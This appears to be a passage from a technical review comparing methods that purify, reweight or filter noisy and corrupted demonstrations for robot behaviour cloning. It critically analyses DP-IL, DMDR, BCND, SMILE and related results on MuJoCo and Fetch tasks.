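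| Ant (4,349) | 0.6 | −73 | −22 | 261 | 6% | 6% |
| | 0.4 | 227 | 292 | 803 | 18% | 13% |
| | 0.25 | 3,514 | 1,500 | 2,547 | 59% | 37% |
| HalfCheetah (4,624) | 0.6 | 567 | 1,262 | 1,365 | 30% | 3% |
| | 0.4 | 1,090 | 1,264 | 2,440 | 53% | 35% |
| | 0.25 | 1,853 | 859 | 4,042 | 87% | 85% |
| Walker2d (4,963) | 0.6 | 523 | 21 | 1,697 | 34% | 34% |
| | 0.4 | 467 | 1,551 | 1,722 | 35% | 5% |
| | 0.25 | 4,362 | 815 | 3,020 | 61% | 53% |
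| Hopper (3,594) | 0.6 | 699 | 743 | 1,000 | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.4 | 1,037 | 2,044 | 3,145 | 88% | 71% |
| | 0.25 | 3,229 | 3,090 | 1,825 | 51% | −251% |

Purification helped in 11 of the 12 datasets, but in five of those it closed no more than about 13 per cent of the gap to the expert's score. The trusted demonstrations, which made up less than a tenth of the data, could not have produced these gains alone. Clones trained only on them scored 29 in Ant, −254 in HalfCheetah, −4 in Walker2d and 320 in Hopper.

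The exception is Hopper with the lightest noise, where purifying the data reduced the clone's return by about 40 per cent. The figures for this case are inconsistent. An earlier version of the paper gave the return as 3,825, the published version gives 1,825, and the published results for individual purification strengths never exceed 1,508. The lower figures seem more likely, since 3,825 would put the clone above the expert. With either lower figure, the clone would have done better without purification.

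The most impressive result, HalfCheetah with the lightest noise, depends partly on a weak baseline. Plain BC scored only 859 there, less than the 1,262 it scored on the noisiest data. On Walker2d, plain BC also scored higher at a noise level of 0.4 (1,551) than at 0.25 (815). Cleaner recordings should not produce worse clones, so something besides the noise was lowering plain BC's scores in these cases.

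With the lightest noise, the policies trained on purified demonstrations in Ant, Walker2d and Hopper all earned less than the average demonstration they had learned from. In Walker2d, the noisy expert earned 4,362, while the policy cloned from unpurified demonstrations earned 815 and the one cloned from purified demonstrations earned 3,020. Much of this loss must come from the cloning itself, perhaps because there was too little data or because errors compounded.

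The policy's own randomness may also contribute. The policies in this study output a mean and a standard deviation, then sample the action from that bell curve. Training such a policy on noisy actions teaches it to reproduce the noise. If the test episodes also sampled actions, the clone's actions would have been as noisy as the expert's, in addition to its own mistakes. Using the mean action instead could avoid this without any purification. Random errors tend to cancel in the mean, so plain BC with mean actions would be a stronger baseline.

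It is also unclear how much DP-IL changes the data. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples, between the HalfCheetah demonstrations and the expert's. Purification reduced it from 0.210 to 0.198 at the heaviest noise and from 0.078 to 0.074 at the lightest. The second reduction is only 5 per cent, yet the return was almost five times as high. One explanation is that 17 of the 23 numbers in each state-action pair describe the state, and the noisy expert really was in those states, so larger corrections to the actions may have little effect on the measure. Another is that purification leaves a little random variation in the data, and training on slightly varied inputs often makes a neural network more stable. A control experiment that added the same small noise without denoising the data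 could separate the two explanations.

DP-IL did worse on recordings of uneven quality, which real logs are likely to contain. When the researchers pooled the datasets from the three noise levels, purification raised the return from 193 to 601 in Ant, from 1,255 to 3,146 in HalfCheetah, from 169 to 1,390 in Walker2d and from 587 to 655 in Hopper. The purified Walker2d and Hopper clones scored lower on the pooled data than on any of the three datasets alone. Perhaps no single purification strength suits both slightly noisy and very noisy recordings.

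Wang and colleagues also tried uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, in which occasional values jump to an extreme. Their plain BC scores for Ant are identical under both types of noise, probably because of a copying error, so the size of the improvement on Ant is uncertain.

### DP-IL with half-trained experts

The half-trained experts are in principle a harder test because their mistakes are consistent. The earlier version of the paper reports plain BC results for the weakest and strongest of these experts in three tasks.

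| Task | Expert's training steps | Demonstrations' average | Plain BC | Purified BC | Share of fully trained expert's return | Distance to fully trained expert closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 1,062 | 1,089 | 1,572 | 36% | 15% |
| | 3 million | 2,649 | 1,356 | 3,414 | 79% | 69% |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 1,491 | 1,314 | 1,530 | 33% | 7% |
| | 3 million | 3,263 | 1,780 | 4,748 | 103% | 104% |
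| Walker2d | 1 million | 1,699 | 501 | 2,208 | 44% | 38% |
| | 3 million | 4,152 | 2,702 | 3,076 | 62% | 17% |

The results are better than one would expect from DP-IL's assumption that a doubtful pair is a good pair plus some disturbance. In HalfCheetah, the clone trained on purified data from the 3-million-step expert slightly outscored the fully trained expert and far outscored its own demonstrations. The setup may have made this easier, because the half-trained programs are earlier copies of the program that produced the trusted demonstrations. By 3 million steps they probably moved in much the same way, so small corrections towards the trusted data would often be right. Demonstrations from a human beginner who uses a different technique from the expert would not have this advantage.

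With the 1-million-step expert, the gains were mostly smaller. The purified HalfCheetah clone scored 1,530, only 39 points more than its demonstrations averaged.

### The choice of purification strength

All the DP-IL scores in the two tables, apart from the disputed Hopper figure, are the best results from five purification strengths. The next table shows how much the score depends on the strength in six of the datasets with noisy experts.

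| Task and noise | No purification | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 30 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.6 | −22 | −133 | −100 | 47 | 202 | 261 |
| Ant, 0.25 | 1,500 | 2,331 | 2,547 | 1,890 | 1,073 | 486 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.25 | 859 | 3,758 | 4,042 | 2,899 | 2,733 | 1,115 |
| Walker2d, 0.25 | 815 | 3,020 | 1,474 | 1,398 | 553 | 311 |
| Hopper, 0.4 | 2,044 | 3,145 | 2,752 | 649 | 815 | 461 |
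| Hopper, 0.25 | 3,090 | 1,508 | 678 | 517 | 379 | 420 |

In Walker2d, going from step 5 to step 10 halves the return, although the added noise only rises from about 0.03 to 0.04. The two settings are adjacent in the range that Wang and colleagues recommend for simple tasks. They support this range by correctly noting that 5 or 10 was the best or nearly the best setting in 19 of 24 datasets, but a defender has to choose a single setting from the range.

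Ant with the heaviest noise, by contrast, needs strong purification. Steps 5 and 10 leave its clone slightly worse than no purification, and only the strongest setting, step 100, gets it to 261. As the Ant noise falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then 0.25, the best step falls from 100 to 50 and then 10. This fits a theorem that Wang and colleagues prove, which says that larger disturbances require stronger purification. In HalfCheetah, however, step 10 is best at all three noise levels, so an estimate of the noise would not be enough to choose the purification strength.

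The researchers chose the best of five strengths for each dataset by comparing the policies' returns. A defender who cannot do this might use step 10 throughout. Purified BC would then beat plain BC in 9 of the 12 noisy-expert datasets instead of 11, and the median share of the expert's return would be about 30 per cent instead of 38. Even this comparison favours the chosen settings, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The Walker2d score of 3,020, for instance, has a standard deviation of 466.

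A defender could instead hold back a few trusted demonstrations and pick the purification strength whose clone best predicts the expert's actions in them. This could be done safely offline, but a low prediction error does not guarantee a high return. The options should include leaving the data unpurified, which would have been the right choice for Hopper with the lightest noise.

### Smoothing filters as purifiers

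A smoothing filter replaces each value with a combination of the values around it, and it needs neither trusted demonstrations nor a trained model. Wang and colleagues compared three filters with DP-IL in Ant. The mean filter takes a plain average, the Gaussian filter gives closer values more weight, and the median filter takes the middle value.

| Ant noise | Plain BC | Mean filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter | DP-IL |
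|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −22 | 182 | 242 | 138 | 261 |
| 0.4 | 292 | 736 | 729 | 437 | 803 |
| 0.25 | 1,500 | 1,786 | 771 | 455 | 2,547 |

At the heaviest noise, the Gaussian filter achieved 93 per cent of DP-IL's improvement, and the 19-point difference is well within DP-IL's standard deviation of 54. At a noise level of 0.4, the Gaussian and mean filters each achieved about 87 per cent of that improvement. These filters need so little computation that a diffusion model is hard to justify on those two datasets, though neither approach produced a robot that walked well.

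The diffusion model has a clear advantage only at the lightest noise. At that level, the Gaussian filter halved the return relative to plain BC and the median filter cut it by more than two thirds, probably because they smoothed away quick movements the gait needs. The mean filter still helped a little. The comparison covers one task, so it is unclear whether filters would do as well in Walker2d or HalfCheetah.

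### DMDR on recordings with added noise

Chen and colleagues used three manipulation tasks and one walking task. In FetchPick a robot arm lifts a block to a target position, in FetchPush it pushes the block there, and in HandRotate a robot hand turns a block to a given orientation. Walker again uses a two-legged robot. Programs trained by reinforcement learning supplied 10,000 state-action pairs for each manipulation task and 20,000 for Walker. The researchers then added zero-mean Gaussian noise at a level of 0.4 in HandRotate and 0.2 in the other tasks. They trained each policy with five seeds and tested it over 100 episodes.

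The paper doesn't report results for a policy cloned from clean demonstrations, but an earlier paper from the same laboratory provides a rough substitute. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) trained plain BC on what appear to be the same FetchPick and HandRotate demonstrations, without noise, and on a smaller set from the same Walker source. The last two columns below use its scores. The ± figures are standard deviations.

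| Task | Plain BC, noisy data | BC after DMDR | Plain BC, clean data (earlier paper) | Approximate gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | 44.4% ± 11.0 | 90.5% ± 4.8 | 91.6% | 98% |
| FetchPush | 68.0% ± 4.8 | 79.6% ± 5.3 | No comparable score | Unknown |
| HandRotate | 45.6% ± 6.2 | 51.7% ± 5.9 | 57.5% | 51% |
| Walker | 4,457 ± 1,051 | 5,066 ± 886 | 6,954 | 24% |

The improvement in FetchPick is large and leaves little room for more. The difference in FetchPush is also well beyond what five seeds would produce by chance. The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks, where the gain is about one standard error in Walker (610 points) and about 1.6 standard errors in HandRotate. The Walker result is more convincing when five policies vote together. DMDR then raises the return from 5,171 to 6,168, and the standard deviations are much smaller both with and without it.

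*Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* reports an average return of 7,064 for the Walker expert. The single purified policy earned about 72 per cent of that, compared with 63 per cent for the unpurified clone.

These ceilings are approximate because success in the arm tasks depends heavily on the test conditions. In an earlier version of *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning*, a clone trained on clean FetchPush data succeeded in 94 per cent of trials when the block and target started in their standard regions, but in only 35 per cent when those regions were twice as large. DMDR's 79.6 per cent could therefore be worse or better than the result from clean data, depending on how the researchers placed the block. The same version has clean scores of 86.8 per cent for FetchPick under standard conditions and 55.5 per cent for HandRotate. Using those scores as the ceilings would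 raise the share of the gap closed to 109 per cent for FetchPick and 62 per cent for HandRotate.

### Where DMDR's improvement comes from

Most of the improvement in FetchPick depends on sorting the data well. When Chen and colleagues chose the clean half at random instead of using their outlier detector, and left the repair stage unchanged, the success rate rose only from 45.4 to 51.2 per cent. Sorting by the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone gave 86.0 per cent, and the full combination gave 91.8 per cent. The local outlier factor on raw values averaged 76.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 28 points, so it probably failed badly in at least one run. The autoencoder seems to make the outlier test more dependable.

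The repair stage is harder to judge. In one variant, the diffusion model did not use the flagged value. It generated a replacement from pure noise, either a new state to go with the recorded action or a new action to go with the recorded state. This gave 89.9 per cent in FetchPick, against 90.5 per cent for restoring the recorded value, so the flagged values contributed almost nothing there. A generated state was probably not the one the robot had been in, but the pair was still a useful example for the policy.

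In FetchPick, then, DMDR may help by selecting good examples and generating more like them, without recovering what the expert did. It may not need the generated examples. The study does not include a policy trained only on the pairs that passed both checks, so it doesn't show how much the repair adds to the sorting.

Walker gives a different picture, and shows that a poor repair can be worse than none.

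| Repair method | FetchPick | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain BC on all noisy data) | 44.4% | 4,457 |
| Random forest predicts the flagged value from its partner | 65.0% | 255 |
| Diffusion model generates the value from pure noise | 89.9% | 3,453 |
| Denoising always starts from step 50 of 100 | 88.2% | 2,703 |
| Denoising starts from the estimated step, for every flagged value | 89.0% | 4,261 |
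| Full DMDR, which leaves lightly noised values alone | 90.5% | 5,066 |

The random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, cannot work out a 17-number Walker state from a 6-number action, and its guesses ruined the policy. The three simplified diffusion methods also scored below plain BC in Walker, though the last of them only slightly. Leaving values unrepaired when their estimated step was below 20 added about 800 points, more than DMDR's whole advantage over plain BC in this task.

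Chen and colleagues found in FetchPick experiments that DMDR is also sensitive to the share of states and actions it treats as reliable.

| Share trusted | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 53.8% | 70.6% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 32.6% | 3.0% |

Trusting too large a share of the values let noise into the repair models' training data, and performance declined gradually. Performance collapsed when the share was too small. At 40 per cent, the number of pairs that passed both checks fell from 2,638 to 1,760, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the raw noisy data. This may be due to poor coverage, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The most typical 40 per cent of values may have included too few of the moments when the arm grasps the block.

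The default of 50 per cent therefore gives the best result but is right next to the point of collapse. A setting of 40 per cent fails, although it seems cautious when noise at a probability of 0.2 leaves about 80 per cent of the states and actions clean. On a new task, where nobody knows exactly where the collapse begins, trusting 60 or 70 per cent would be safer. In FetchPick, this would have lowered the result by only 3 to 6 points.

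### Other noise distributions and other kinds of policy

To check that DMDR does not depend on Gaussian noise, Chen and colleagues repeated FetchPick with six other kinds of noise at the same level of 0.2. The final column again uses the clean score of 91.6 per cent from the earlier paper.

| Noise | Plain BC | BC after DMDR | Approximate gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44.4% | 90.5% | 98% |
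| Laplacian (more frequent large errors) | 54.0% | 87.4% | 89% |
| Uniform | 74.8% | 72.0% | −17% |
| Gaussian, shifted by +0.4 | 8.8% | 76.4% | 82% |
| Uniform, shifted by +0.4 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 39% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform | 17.8% | 82.2% | 87% |
| Two Gaussians, centred on +0.4 and −0.4 | 45.4% | 89.2% | 95% |

DMDR did not help against uniform noise. Chen and colleagues explain that uniform noise spreads samples evenly, so a corrupted sample has about the same density as its neighbours and the outlier test cannot detect it. The size of the errors may matter too. At the standard deviation the researchers used, 1/6, uniform noise never exceeds 0.29, whereas about one in twelve Gaussian errors would. Without large errors, DMDR has less to detect and less damage to repair, as plain BC's 74.8 per cent shows.

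The shifted noise did the most harm to plain BC. If a fifth of the recorded actions are too high by 0.4, the average action is too high by 0.08, and the clone learns that offset. DMDR recovered much of the loss because the other four fifths of the actions had no shift. Plain BC's 17.8 per cent with an equal mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise is puzzling, because it scored 44.4 per cent with Gaussian noise alone and 74.8 per cent with uniform noise alone, and both are centred on zero. The large recovery with the mixture may be partly due to an unluckily low baseline.

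Implicit BC and Diffusion Policy, which are more elaborate than ordinary BC, suffered more from the Gaussian noise. Implicit BC learns to score state-action pairs and searches for the action with the best score. It succeeded in 3.0 per cent of FetchPick trials with noisy data and in 44.6 per cent after DMDR. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions with a diffusion model, rose from 25.8 to 97.4 per cent. Ordinary BC averages conflicting actions, which cancels part of the noise. Diffusion Policy is trained to reproduce the full range of actions in its data, which is an advantage with clean data but means that it also reproduces corrupted actions.

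The purified score of 97.4 per cent is higher than the 83.9 per cent that *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* reports for Diffusion Policy with clean FetchPick data. Differences in training and testing between the two papers are a simpler explanation than DMDR's restored examples being better for training than the originals, though that might be true. These differences could also affect the 98 per cent figure for ordinary BC, which is based on the same earlier paper.

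## Comparisons with discarding or down-weighting bad data

Instead of repairing suspect demonstrations, a defender can delete them, or keep them and count them less. Either choice puts a weight w_i on each term of the cloning loss:

L(θ) = − Σ w_i · log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Plain BC gives every pair a weight of 1, and deletion gives suspect pairs a weight of 0. If no recording has a good action for some region of states, no set of weights can supply one, but a purifier could in principle. However, purification sometimes turns a good recording into a bad one, as the Hopper results in the previous section show, whereas weighting leaves the recordings unchanged.

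### Weights from the policy itself

BCND (Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations) needs no trusted data. It trains a policy, then trains again with each state-action pair weighted by the probability the earlier policy assigned to the recorded action, and repeats this several times.

BCND strengthens whichever action is more common, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the steering log contains the offset 1.00 many times, with the right action of −0.50 in 60 per cent of cases and the wrong action of −0.10 in the rest. If the policy outputs a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, plain BC predicts the average, −0.34. One round of BCND's reweighting moves the prediction to −0.38, and a second moves it to −0.41. If the wrong action has the 60 per cent majority instead, the prediction starts at −0.26 and moves to −0.22 and then −0.19.

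Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) add in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* that a correct but difficult example can have a high loss early in training, and BCND then wrongly reduces its weight.

### Weights from trusted demonstrations

DWBC (discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning) uses a small trusted set to train a discriminator, a classifier that separates trusted pairs from the rest, and gives more weight to the suspect pairs that look trusted. DemoDICE also starts from trusted demonstrations, but it estimates how often a policy visits each state and action in the long run and uses this estimate to regulate the cloning. Both methods use the same inputs as DP-IL, so they are its most natural competitors.

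### SMILE: a diffusion model that deletes

*Good Better Best* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to choose which demonstrations to delete. Its method, SMILE, adds noise only to the recorded actions and trains a network to predict that noise. To judge a demonstration, SMILE takes the current policy's action in each recorded state and calculates how many denoising steps would bring that action closest to the recorded one. If the number is zero, SMILE treats the policy as at least as good as the demonstrator and deletes the demonstration. It repeats the check every 2,500 training iterations and stops when about ten demonstrations remain.

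In HalfCheetah, when the policy's average return was about 2,460, SMILE estimated 0.00 steps for demonstrations with negative returns and 3.13 for those with returns between 3,000 and 4,000. When the policy's return reached about 6,180, no demonstrations with returns below 3,000 remained. The ranking was less reliable among the better demonstrations, but SMILE still kept the best ones.

SMILE reached the expert's level in most of the MuJoCo tasks, and did much worse in most of them without its filter. The test suited SMILE well because the noise had the form it assumes and some demonstrations were nearly clean. Yuan and colleagues had recorded ten trajectories at each of several levels of executed Gaussian noise. If every demonstration in a dataset were poor, the filter would have no good ones to keep.

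### Median-of-means BC

The median-of-means method of Liu and colleagues has a guarantee against an attacker who picks a fraction ε < 1/2 of the state-action pairs and replaces them with arbitrary values. The method doesn't need a trusted set.

The method splits the N pairs at random into batches of size b, calculates the average loss of each batch, and trains on the batch with the median value. More precisely, it trains two policies against each other and takes the median of the difference between their losses. If a fraction ε of the pairs is corrupted, b must be at most 1/(3ε). This gives at least 3εN batches, so the εN corrupted pairs can affect at most a third of them. The median therefore lies within the range of the clean batches, however extreme the corrupted values are.

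For a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert, Liu and colleagues prove that the following bound holds with high probability, up to a constant factor:

expert's return − clone's return ≤ (1/(1 − γ)²) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ )

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. The first term under the root shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second term, τ, does not. τ consists of an error proportional to ε and any error left by the optimiser not finding the best solution.

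The bound is weak in practice. If γ is 0.99 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. With 1 per cent corruption, unlimited data, perfect optimisation and all constants equal to 1, the bound allows a loss of 10,000 × √0.01, or 1,000. It would rule out total failure only at corruption rates below 0.01 per cent. The theorem allows any ε below one half, but its batch rule cannot hold when ε is above one third, because a batch needs at least one pair. At 20 per cent corruption, the rule permits only one pair per batch.

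The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues used 60,000 pairs from four simulated walking tasks and replaced up to 20 per cent of the recorded actions with either uniform noise or random extreme values (−1 or +1). Median-of-means BC performed nearly as well as the expert throughout and better than BCND, while plain BC failed badly.

The median-of-means BC experiments also included a clone trained on a clean dataset of the same size, which the DP-IL and DMDR studies did not. At 15 per cent corruption, with datasets from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs, median-of-means BC nearly matched that clone. More data did not fix plain BC. If random extremes replace 15 per cent of the labels, the average label is only 85 per cent of the expert's action, however many labels there are.

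This is strong evidence for discarding bad data, but the case was easy. All the recorded states were correct, most labels near any given state were correct, and the attacker did not choose the replacement values to damage a particular policy.

### Density-ratio weighting at 100 per cent contamination

Pandian and Baheri weight whole trajectories. They write the dataset's distribution as p = (1 − α) · p_clean + α · p_bad, where α is the contaminated fraction. The ideal weight for a trajectory is p_clean/p, because the weighted loss on the mixed data then equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean data. They estimate this ratio as d/(1 − d), where d is a discriminator's probability that the trajectory came from the trusted set, and clip it to between 0.001 and C = 2.

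They prove that the weighted loss differs from the clean loss by at most

2C · R_N + B√(2C² log(2/δ)/N) + B(1 + C)² · δ_d + B · E_clip

with probability at least 1 − δ. R_N measures how flexible the class of policies is, B is the largest possible loss on a trajectory, δ_d is the discriminator's average error, and E_clip is the bias from limiting the weights. The proof assumes that B is finite and that every kind of clean trajectory also has some chance of appearing in the main dataset.

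Pandian and Baheri describe the guarantee as independent of the contamination rate α, but this requires C to be at least 1/(1 − α). They set C to 2, which is large enough only up to 50 per cent contamination. At 80 per cent, C would have to be 5, which would raise the multiplier on the discriminator's error from 9 to 36. At 95 per cent, C would have to be 20, and the multiplier would be 441.

At 100 per cent the main dataset contains no clean trajectories, so the second assumption fails. A perfect discriminator would then give every trajectory the minimum weight of 0.001. The weighted loss would be a thousandth of plain BC's loss, and the same policy would minimise both. Training would also be almost the same, because the Adam optimiser they use largely compensates for the smaller gradients. Weighted and plain BC should therefore perform about equally.

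In HalfCheetah with all actions poisoned by heavy random noise, Pandian and Baheri report returns above 10,000 for weighted BC and about 2,500 for plain BC. An imperfect discriminator would assign uneven weights, but every label would still be noisy. Clean trajectories in the policy's training data, for example from the trusted set, could explain the result, but Pandian and Baheri state that the trusted set guides only the weights.

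Another result is hard to explain. Their transition poisoning shuffles the recorded next states, which do not appear in the BC loss, yet they report that it reduces plain BC's performance by 40 to 50 per cent. The results at 20 and 40 per cent contamination fit the theory better, and the method generally beat plain BC at those levels. At low levels of random state noise, it sometimes did 3 to 7 per cent worse than the best alternative.

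### DP-IL against the weighting methods

Wang and colleagues compared DP-IL with BCND, DWBC and DemoDICE on 24 datasets and gave every method the trusted demonstrations. Each cell below lists the best of the three weighting methods, its return, and the return of purified BC. "Worst data" means the heaviest executed noise or the least trained expert.

| Task and demonstrator | Worst data | Middle | Best data |
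|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, noisy | BCND 28; purified 261 | BCND 199; purified 803 | BCND 1,951; purified 2,547 |
| Ant, half-trained | DWBC 1,545; purified 1,402 | DWBC 1,725; purified 1,982 | DWBC 2,484; purified 3,414 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | BCND 1,267; purified 1,365 | BCND 1,862; purified 2,440 | BCND 834; purified 4,042 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained | BCND 1,498; purified 1,530 | DWBC 2,676; purified 2,714 | DWBC 4,722; purified 4,748 |
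| Walker2d, noisy | DWBC 1,039; purified 1,697 | BCND 1,635; purified 1,722 | DWBC 2,322; purified 3,020 |
| Walker2d, half-trained | DemoDICE 1,749; purified 2,208 | DWBC 2,114; purified 3,162 | DWBC 2,637; purified 3,076 |
| Hopper, noisy | DemoDICE 995; purified 1,000 | BCND 2,119; purified 3,145 | DemoDICE 3,207; purified 1,825 |
| Hopper, half-trained | DemoDICE 2,336; purified 2,408 | DemoDICE 2,265; purified 2,323 | DemoDICE 3,306; purified 2,265 |

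Purification has the higher average in 21 of the 24 datasets. In one of those, HalfCheetah with the middle half-trained expert, plain BC scored higher still, at 2,789. Several other wins are effectively ties, such as 1,000 against 995 in Hopper and 4,748 against 4,722 in HalfCheetah. The loss in Ant may also be a tie, because the earlier version of the paper reported 1,572 for the purified clone. The DWBC averages for Hopper are the same for noisy and half-trained experts, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to judge DWBC in that task.

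DemoDICE clearly beat the purified clone only twice, both times on the best Hopper data, which needed little repair. With the lightest noise, it scored 3,207 to the clone's 1,825, almost matching the demonstrations' average of 3,229.

Weighting did worst on the noisiest Ant data, where none of the three methods scored above 28. The robot fails to walk in all of these recordings, so there was little good data to weight more heavily. DWBC did much better on data from the half-trained experts, probably because many of their actions are close to what the full expert would do.

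The comparison favours DP-IL in one respect, because its scores are the best of five purification strengths. The published margins are fair only if the weighting methods received similar tuning. The previous section gave results at each strength for six noisy datasets. With purification fixed at step 10, DP-IL beats the best weighting method on only three of them. It loses on Ant with the heaviest noise (−100 against 28), Walker2d with the lightest (1,474 against 2,322) and Hopper with the lightest (678 against 3,207).

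Weighting should work best on recordings of mixed quality, because some of them are good enough to favour. The next table covers the pooled data from all three noise levels. Its last column shows the results of plain BC trained only on the lightest-noise recordings, which is roughly what a defender could achieve by identifying those recordings perfectly and deleting the rest.

| Task | Best weighting method, pooled data | Purified BC, pooled data | Plain BC, lightest noise only |
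|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 411 (BCND) | 601 | 1,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 921 (BCND) | 3,146 | 859 |
| Walker2d | 488 (DemoDICE) | 1,390 | 815 |
| Hopper | 605 (DemoDICE) | 655 | 3,090 |

Purification beat weighting in all four tasks, but perfect sorting would have beaten purification by a wide margin in Ant and Hopper. The weighting methods evidently failed to find the good recordings. In every task, sorting first and then purifying only the least noisy recordings would have done better than purifying the whole pool. A defender who can tell good recordings from bad ones may therefore benefit from deleting the worst before purifying the rest.

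### DMDR against BCND and ensembles

Chen and colleagues compared DMDR only with methods that need no trusted data, so they excluded DWBC and DemoDICE. Their version of BCND trains five policies and combines their outputs, so the fairest comparison is with five policies trained on DMDR's restored data. They also tested five plain BC policies, which shows how much of the improvement comes from using several policies.

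| Task | Five plain BC policies | BCND, five policies | One policy after DMDR | Five policies after DMDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | 51.4% | 52.9% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| FetchPush | 72.3% | 71.0% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| HandRotate | 51.0% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 55.4% |
| Walker | 5,171 | 5,145 | 5,066 | 6,168 |

BCND's reweighting barely improved on a plain ensemble except in HandRotate, where it gained 4 points and matched DMDR. DMDR was far ahead in FetchPick and clearly ahead in Walker when both methods used five policies. In Walker, a single policy trained on restored data did slightly worse than five policies trained on the noisy data, so an engineer could get a similar improvement there by training an ensemble instead of repairing the data.

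A side experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that discarding data can hurt performance by leaving too little to train on. The five plain policies in the table each trained on the whole noisy dataset. When each policy instead trained on a separate fifth of the data, with the same share of noisy examples, success fell from 51.4 to 30.6 per cent in FetchPick and from 51.0 to 32.0 per cent in HandRotate. The full dataset had only 10,000 pairs, and the policies needed more than a fifth of it, even with the noisy examples included.

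### What perfect filtering leaves behind

Practical filters make mistakes, so a poor result from filtering may only mean that the filter was bad. *ADG* avoids this problem by using the known locations of the corruption to remove every corrupted sample and nothing else. It added uniform random noise to the states at 30 per cent of time steps in three walking datasets, then trained five offline reinforcement learning algorithms on clean, noised, filtered and recovered versions of the data.

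Even this perfect filter did not fully restore performance, especially when the researchers kept only a tenth of each dataset. The shortfall was largest for the two algorithms that learn from sequences, which could not work properly with incomplete trajectories. These two did much better with recovered data. For the three algorithms that learn from single transitions, recovery was about as good as perfect filtering, even though the recovery method had to find the corruption itself.

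Plain BC was not among the five, and filtering would remove less of its data. An algorithm that learns from transitions needs both a state and the next state. If noise hits 30 per cent of states independently, both are clean in only 49 per cent of transitions, so perfect filtering removes about half. BC needs only one state and its action, so it keeps 70 per cent of its examples, and each is as useful as before. The broken sequences in *ADG* are therefore no reason to expect perfect filtering to fail for plain BC.

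The result probably carries over to policies that output several actions at once. If corruption affects both states and actions at 30 per cent of time steps, a block of eight steps has a 6 per cent chance of being entirely clean. Deleting every damaged block would leave very little training data, so the defender would have to repair the blocks or leave the bad steps out of the loss. Plain BC can also suffer from a shortage of data, as the split ensembles in FetchPick suggest, but that depends on how many pairs remain, not on whether they are consecutive.

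### When repair should beat removal

Deleting a pair loses information, while repairing it may leave some error behind. A small calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose n recordings lie near a given state and their labels scatter around the right action with a standard deviation of w. A fraction q of them had a consistent error, and repair has reduced that error to r without changing the scatter. The squared error of the average label is then

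- w² / (n(1 − q)) if the defender deletes exactly the corrupted labels
- w²/n + q²r² if the defender keeps the repaired labels

Repairing corrupt labels is better than deleting them perfectly when r² is below w² / (n·q·(1 − q)), where r is the error left after repair, w is the scatter in the labels, n is the number of recordings near the state, and q is the fraction of labels that are corrupt. In the steering example, w was 0.1 and a wrong label started 0.40 from the right action. Purification reduced that error to 0.10 at a strength of 50 and to 0.03 at a strength of 100. If 30 per cent of labels are corrupt, the stronger repair beats perfect deletion with up to about 50 recordings near the state, and the weaker one only with fewer than five. More recordings favour deletion because averaging reduces the scatter but not the error left by repair.

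This helps to explain why Liu and colleagues came close to clean performance by discarding suspect pairs when they had tens of thousands of pairs and at most a fifth of the labels were corrupted. Repair is most promising when data are scarce or the robot has so many joints and sensors that few recordings resemble one another. It is also more attractive when the filter is unreliable and would delete many good pairs.

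For repair to improve much on discarding, the corrupted value must still contain useful information. A slightly noisy action narrows down what the expert did, but a random extreme value gives almost no information about it. To replace such a value, the repair model has to use the clean pairs to predict the action from the state, which is the same task as behaviour cloning. The replacement therefore adds little to what a clone could learn from the clean pairs alone.

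If the noisy actions were executed when the data was recorded, deleting a state-action pair also loses a real state that may be useful as an example of recovery, whereas correcting only the action keeps it. Removal is safer when plenty of good data remain. If the recordings are already good, as in the best Hopper datasets, the defender may do better to leave them unchanged.

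## Evidence from human demonstrations

In the experiments covered so far, programs generated the demonstrations and researchers chose the faults. People make different kinds of mistakes, and the only test of DP-IL on human recordings is small. Two other methods have stronger evidence. Neither repairs the data before training, so their results also bear on whether purification has to be a separate step.

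### How human error differs from added noise

Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), describe a recorded action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant to show and ε is an error whose distribution depends on the state. The error may come from a difficult task, poor attention, joystick delay or lack of skill. Nobody records a*, so human data have no clean version from which to calculate gap closed.

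Human errors also persist across time steps. A driver who reacts late is usually wrong for many steps in a row, which makes averaging less effective. Suppose 100 recorded steering actions lie near the same offset, each with a typical error of 0.4. If the errors are independent, their average is off by about 0.04. If the actions come from five drivers who each hold one error for 20 steps, the average is off by about 0.18. Smoothing filters, *ADG* and other methods that compare a time step with its neighbours will also work less well, because the neighbours share the error.

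People tend to make mistakes at the same difficult moments. If most demonstrators hesitate before grasping an object, hesitation is the typical action in that state, so DMDR's outlier detector would probably classify it as clean.

People can demonstrate the same task differently without making errors. One driver may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but the average of their actions leads straight into it. A purifier whose trusted demonstrations all pass on the left could treat passing on the right as corruption.

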